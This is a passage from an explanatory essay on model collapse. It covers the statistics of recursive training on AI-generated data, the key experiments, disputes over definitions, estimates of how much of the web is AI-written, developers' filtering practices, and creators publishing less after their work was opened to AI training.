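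The variance also shrinks. The usual method of estimation, maximum likelihood, chooses the curve that makes the observed works most probable. It measures how far the works lie from their own average, which always fits them a little better than the true average does. With n works per generation, each step multiplies the expected variance by (n − 1) ÷ n, so after t generations the share left is

((n − 1) ÷ n)^t

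For 100 works and 100 generations, the average variance remaining is 0.99^100, or about 37% of the original. A typical run keeps only about 13%. The average is higher because the variance happens to grow in a few runs.

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the variance still shrinks towards zero even when the estimate of it is corrected to be right on average. This happens because chance errors multiply from one generation to the next. For example, a fall of 10% followed by a rise of 10% leaves only 99% of the original.

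But the process is slow when there is a lot of data. With 10,000 works per generation, the formula gives a loss of only 1% after 100 generations. Suresh and colleagues also studied a model that learns only how often each word occurs. A word that appears 1,000 times in the original text will almost certainly survive 100 generations, while one that appears ten times will probably vanish.

### The experiment that made collapse famous

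Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, gave the first prominent demonstration of this collapse in language models. They took OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then, for each 64-token block of the articles, they had the model write the next 64 tokens. This produced an artificial collection as large as the original, which they used to train the next version of the model, and they repeated the process for nine generations.

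Each model's perplexity on real articles measured how badly it predicted their text, so lower is better. Training on real articles had cut perplexity from 115 to 34. Models trained only on generated text did 20 to 28 points worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

When the researchers included a random 10% of the original articles in each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly. They also generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so tends to leave out unusual wording even in a single generation. The harshest version of the experiment therefore trained models on less varied text and removed all human text, whereas most old human pages on the real web stay online.

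### When AI text joins human text

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens if AI data accumulates alongside the original data. They trained small language models from scratch on a collection of simple children's stories and had each model write a new collection of the same size. They then either replaced the old stories with the new ones or kept both.

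With replacement, each generation of models predicted the original kind of story less accurately than the one before. With accumulation, later models did as well as the first one or better. Part of the benefit came from having more data, but when the researchers made the replacement collections equally large, the decline slowed but did not stop. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so this is better evidence about the feedback loop than about human prose.

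Models that generate pictures of faces did less well. Their error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and they seemed to lose details such as glasses.

The team also proved that, in a simple statistical model, an error of 1 in the first generation grows to 10 by the tenth if each generation's data replaces the last. If the data accumulates instead, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the data and raises the error by one hundredth. The total error is about 1.55 after ten generations and never passes 1.65. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) adds that accumulation protects mathematically well-behaved models, but that some others can still collapse badly.

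### What survives selection

People also rarely reuse AI output exactly as it comes. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tested whether checking the output helps on a numerical task. A model trained on 10 million unchecked AI examples did worse than the model that generated them, which had learned from a fiftieth as many examples. When a perfect checker selected the examples, accuracy nearly doubled. Real checkers make mistakes, and *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows that whether a flawed one helps depends on its biases, how strictly it selects and how much AI data it can select from.

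Pictures and novels have no perfect checker, so selection depends on people's choices. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and users enlarge the one they like. The training set JourneyDB contains only these enlarged pictures. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove that if each generation of a model learns only from such choices, the output moves steadily towards what people like best, and everything they like less disappears.

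Suppose a model produces equal numbers of bright and dark pictures, and that people who see one of each choose the bright one 60% of the time. The next model learns only from the pictures people chose out of random pairs. If p is the share of bright pictures in one generation, the share in the next is

p + 0.2p(1 − p)

The share of bright pictures rises from 50% to 55% after one generation, 89% after ten and almost 99% after twenty. Dark pictures nearly vanish, although people had chosen them 40% of the time. If the original human pictures instead make up half of each training set, the bright share settles at about 55%.

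A quality filter affects later work as well as the current audience, because the next model learns from what the filter lets through. Selecting for correctness is fairly safe because nobody wants the wrong answers it removes, but selecting for taste can remove work that a large minority prefers, even as it improves the average picture.

People's tastes may also drift towards whatever they see most. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, show that a kind of work with a large enough early lead can then take over completely, though a different kind might have won from another starting point. The success of songs in Music Lab depended on early downloads in a similar way. If each round of training includes enough outside data, the mix of work always settles in the same place, regardless of any early lead.

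### The dispute over the word

Researchers still disagree about whether mixing human and AI data prevents collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that it generally doesn't, unless the AI share shrinks towards zero. In one of its tests, the dataset was fixed at 500 examples, so every AI example replaced a human one. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, the AI examples were added to the human ones.

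The two sides also use the word "collapse" differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Some papers count any rise in error on human data as collapse, while others count only a rise without limit. Other definitions are based on shrinking variety, the loss of rare cases or the appearance of invented ones. A model whose error rises from 10 to 12 and then stays there has collapsed under the first definition but not the second.

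In a study of AI-generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the study reported a collapse, but Gerstgrasser's team cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids one.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that predictions of catastrophe depend on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all earlier data, but that the loss of rare cases is a real threat. Two of them, Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation study, so they are partly defending their own result. By contrast, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that even a small proportion of AI data can cause collapse and that recovery is then nearly impossible.

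A useful standard from *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) is whether a model does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. For creative work, though, losing rare cases probably matters more than average error, because the most original books and songs are rare cases.

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies a situation closer to the web, where new human and AI data arrive together and the developer can't tell them apart. For data that follow a bell curve, it proves that any fixed share of human data, however small, is eventually enough to recover the true curve.

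The estimate of the average can take a very long time to improve when AI produces most of the new data. If AI produces less than half, the estimate improves at the best possible rate, and halving its squared error takes about twice as much data. If AI produces 90%, halving the squared error takes about 32 times as much.

### How much of the web is AI text?

AI text still seems to be on a minority of web pages. Researchers measure it mainly by using the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies billions of pages. Many language models are trained on text from this archive, so it is a good guide to what developers have to filter.

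Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl's snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran one AI detector on every page and a second on the English ones. They treated flags on pages from before 2022 as false positives and used texts of known origin to estimate how much AI writing the detectors missed. In its simplest form, the correction is

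true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 27% of English pages. If it wrongly flags 4.5% of human-written pages and correctly flags 72% of AI-written ones, about 33% of the pages are actually AI-written.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. It counted the pages a detector flagged, without correcting for those it missed. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English pages from when they first appeared, using the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages.

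| Study | Pages | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly published in mid-2025 | 35% |

All these figures include human text that AI edited, so they overstate how much of the web AI wrote from scratch. The figures for newer pages are higher because much of the web predates ChatGPT. But only 10–15% of pages have a publication date that software can read, as the Pew Research Center notes, and those pages may not be typical.

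The gap between 10% and 33% for English pages is harder to explain. If the detector used for the lower figure missed three in ten AI pages, correcting for that would raise that figure only to about 13%. The two teams also extracted the text and set the detector's threshold differently, so the share for the whole English web is uncertain.

AI text is spread unevenly across websites. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 27.5% of pages from sites with the fewest important links, such as those of small businesses, but on only 11.6% of pages from the best-connected sites. The share is nearly 30% for .com addresses and about 6% for those of American government bodies and universities. Estimates for other languages are less reliable, because the main detector caught only about a third of the AI text in a multilingual test.

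Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages were about a third more alike in meaning than other pages. They found no significant sign that factual accuracy fell as AI text spread, although most Americans they surveyed believed it had. If these findings hold more widely, the immediate risk to training data is a loss of variety rather than an increase in errors.

### How developers filter the web

Developers discard most of the data they collect, starting with duplicates. In 2021, Katherine Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a widely used collection of web text. Removing duplicates made models about ten times less likely to reproduce memorised passages. This filtering works well against copied spam, but it can miss AI articles that make the same points in different words.

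Developers then use quality classifiers, small models that score each page. To build the classifier for the FineWeb-Edu collection, researchers had a language model grade several hundred thousand pages for educational value and trained the classifier to imitate the grades. This filter removed about 92% of the text. According to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025), the classifier for another collection, DCLM, learned from AI-written answers as examples of good text and ordinary web pages as examples of bad text.

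A classifier like that could favour AI-like prose, and even a modest preference would greatly increase the AI-written share of the training data. Suppose 24% of pages are AI-written and the classifier keeps 10% of the human pages. If it keeps 20% of the AI pages, they will make up 39% of the training data. If it keeps only 5% of them, they will make up 14%.

The evidence that quality filters favour AI text is mixed. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) applied standard quality filters to human and AI comments. The filters put most AI comments in the middle tier and spread human comments more widely. They favoured structured, informative text and underrepresented ordinary social conversation. They could therefore discard some of the most distinctive human writing, even though they didn't simply rank AI above people.

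A classifier's scores can also change with its training data. Training on AI text made Xion and Nejdl's search systems rank AI passages higher, and a quality classifier trained on a web full of AI text might likewise score AI text higher.

Source weighting gives trusted sources a larger share of the training text than their size would. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, Wikipedia made up about 0.6% of the available text but 3% of the text used in training. Giving more weight to well-connected sites should also reduce the share of AI text, because those sites have less of it. But it leaves less room for small personal sites, which might contain dialects, hobbies and local knowledge that rarely appear elsewhere.

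Developers also add AI-generated text to training data on purpose. About 40% of the training mixture for Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, was this kind of "synthetic" data. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o, the model that had produced much of the data, on some science and mathematics tests. Good synthetic data can therefore help a model outperform the one that generated it, at least where developers can check the answers.

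Synthetic data needs filtering too. *BhashaKritika* (2025) describes a large synthetic collection for Indian languages. Quality classifiers flagged 3.4% of the output as poor, and an average of 7.6% failed a separate check for consistent language. Rewriting can also remove some faults of the original, as well as add new ones. One measure of religious bias in Hindi textbook-style text fell from 1.43 in the source documents to 1.14 in the synthetic text.

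Text written by people can also be bad training data. In October 2025, Shuo Xing and colleagues further trained existing language models on posts from X. One model scored 57.2 on a reasoning test after training on only short, highly popular posts, compared with 74.9 after the same amount of training on other posts. Popularity predicted the damage better than shortness did. A developer who measured quality by clicks and shares could therefore choose text that makes a model worse.

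### Will people keep supplying new work?

Training sets that accumulate data keep old human work, but models also need new work to learn about new events and styles. Some people publish less when they learn that AI companies may use their work.

In 2020, the free photo site Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 nature photos for uses that included training commercial AI. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* compares photographers whose work was in the dataset to others on the site. Those in the dataset were more likely to leave Unsplash, and those who stayed cut their monthly uploads by about 40%. Professionals and more successful photographers reacted most strongly.

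The new photos from the affected group were also about 30% less novel and 5% less varied than before, measured by how closely their keywords matched those of existing pictures. Most of this change was due to which photographers left, rather than those who stayed changing their subjects. A rough calculation in the study suggests that opening the whole catalogue to commercial AI would have halved the flow of new photos.

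These photographers' activity on Instagram showed no similar drop, so they hadn't given up photography. The loss was to Unsplash and to anyone relying on it for data. The photographers had been giving their pictures away, and people who earn money from a site might be less willing to leave it.

In November 2022, the online gallery DeviantArt added an AI image generator and made members' art available for training by default. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, found that digital artists then published 21% fewer works there, relative to people who make physical crafts. The quality of each artist's published work stayed the same. Because the generator and the training policy arrived together, the drop could reflect artists' wish to protect their work, their response to new competition, or both.

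These losses most affect developers who depend on open sites. A company that can pay artists or license a publisher's archive can still get new human work, so the flood may make such work more valuable without making it unavailable to everyone.

### Why have models kept improving?

As Turgeman and Tirer point out, generative models have continued to improve dramatically while AI text has spread. This is strong evidence against the prediction that a polluted web would soon make new models useless. It doesn't show that the AI text was harmless, because developers were also using more data, more computing power and better training methods, and the gains from these could easily hide a small loss from worse data. Meta, for example, trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

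For their 2024 work on the FineWeb collection, Guilherme Penedo and colleagues trained models of the same size on equal amounts of text from different Common Crawl snapshots. Snapshots from after ChatGPT's release contained more stock AI phrases, but models trained on them did no worse on standard tests. AI text was much rarer then than it is now, so the result may not hold for current snapshots.

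Dolezal and colleagues expect the flood to have little effect on the later stages of a model's training, because developers mostly make new data for those stages or use tasks that give the model feedback. This protects mathematics and programming better than fiction, since software can check a proof or run a program, but there is no comparable test for a good story.

A general collapse therefore looks unlikely as long as developers keep old human text and select new text carefully. A gradual narrowing of style is more plausible, and standard tests could easily miss it. If one story in 10,000 uses a particular regional style, a model could lose that style and still predict the other 9,999 stories as well as before.
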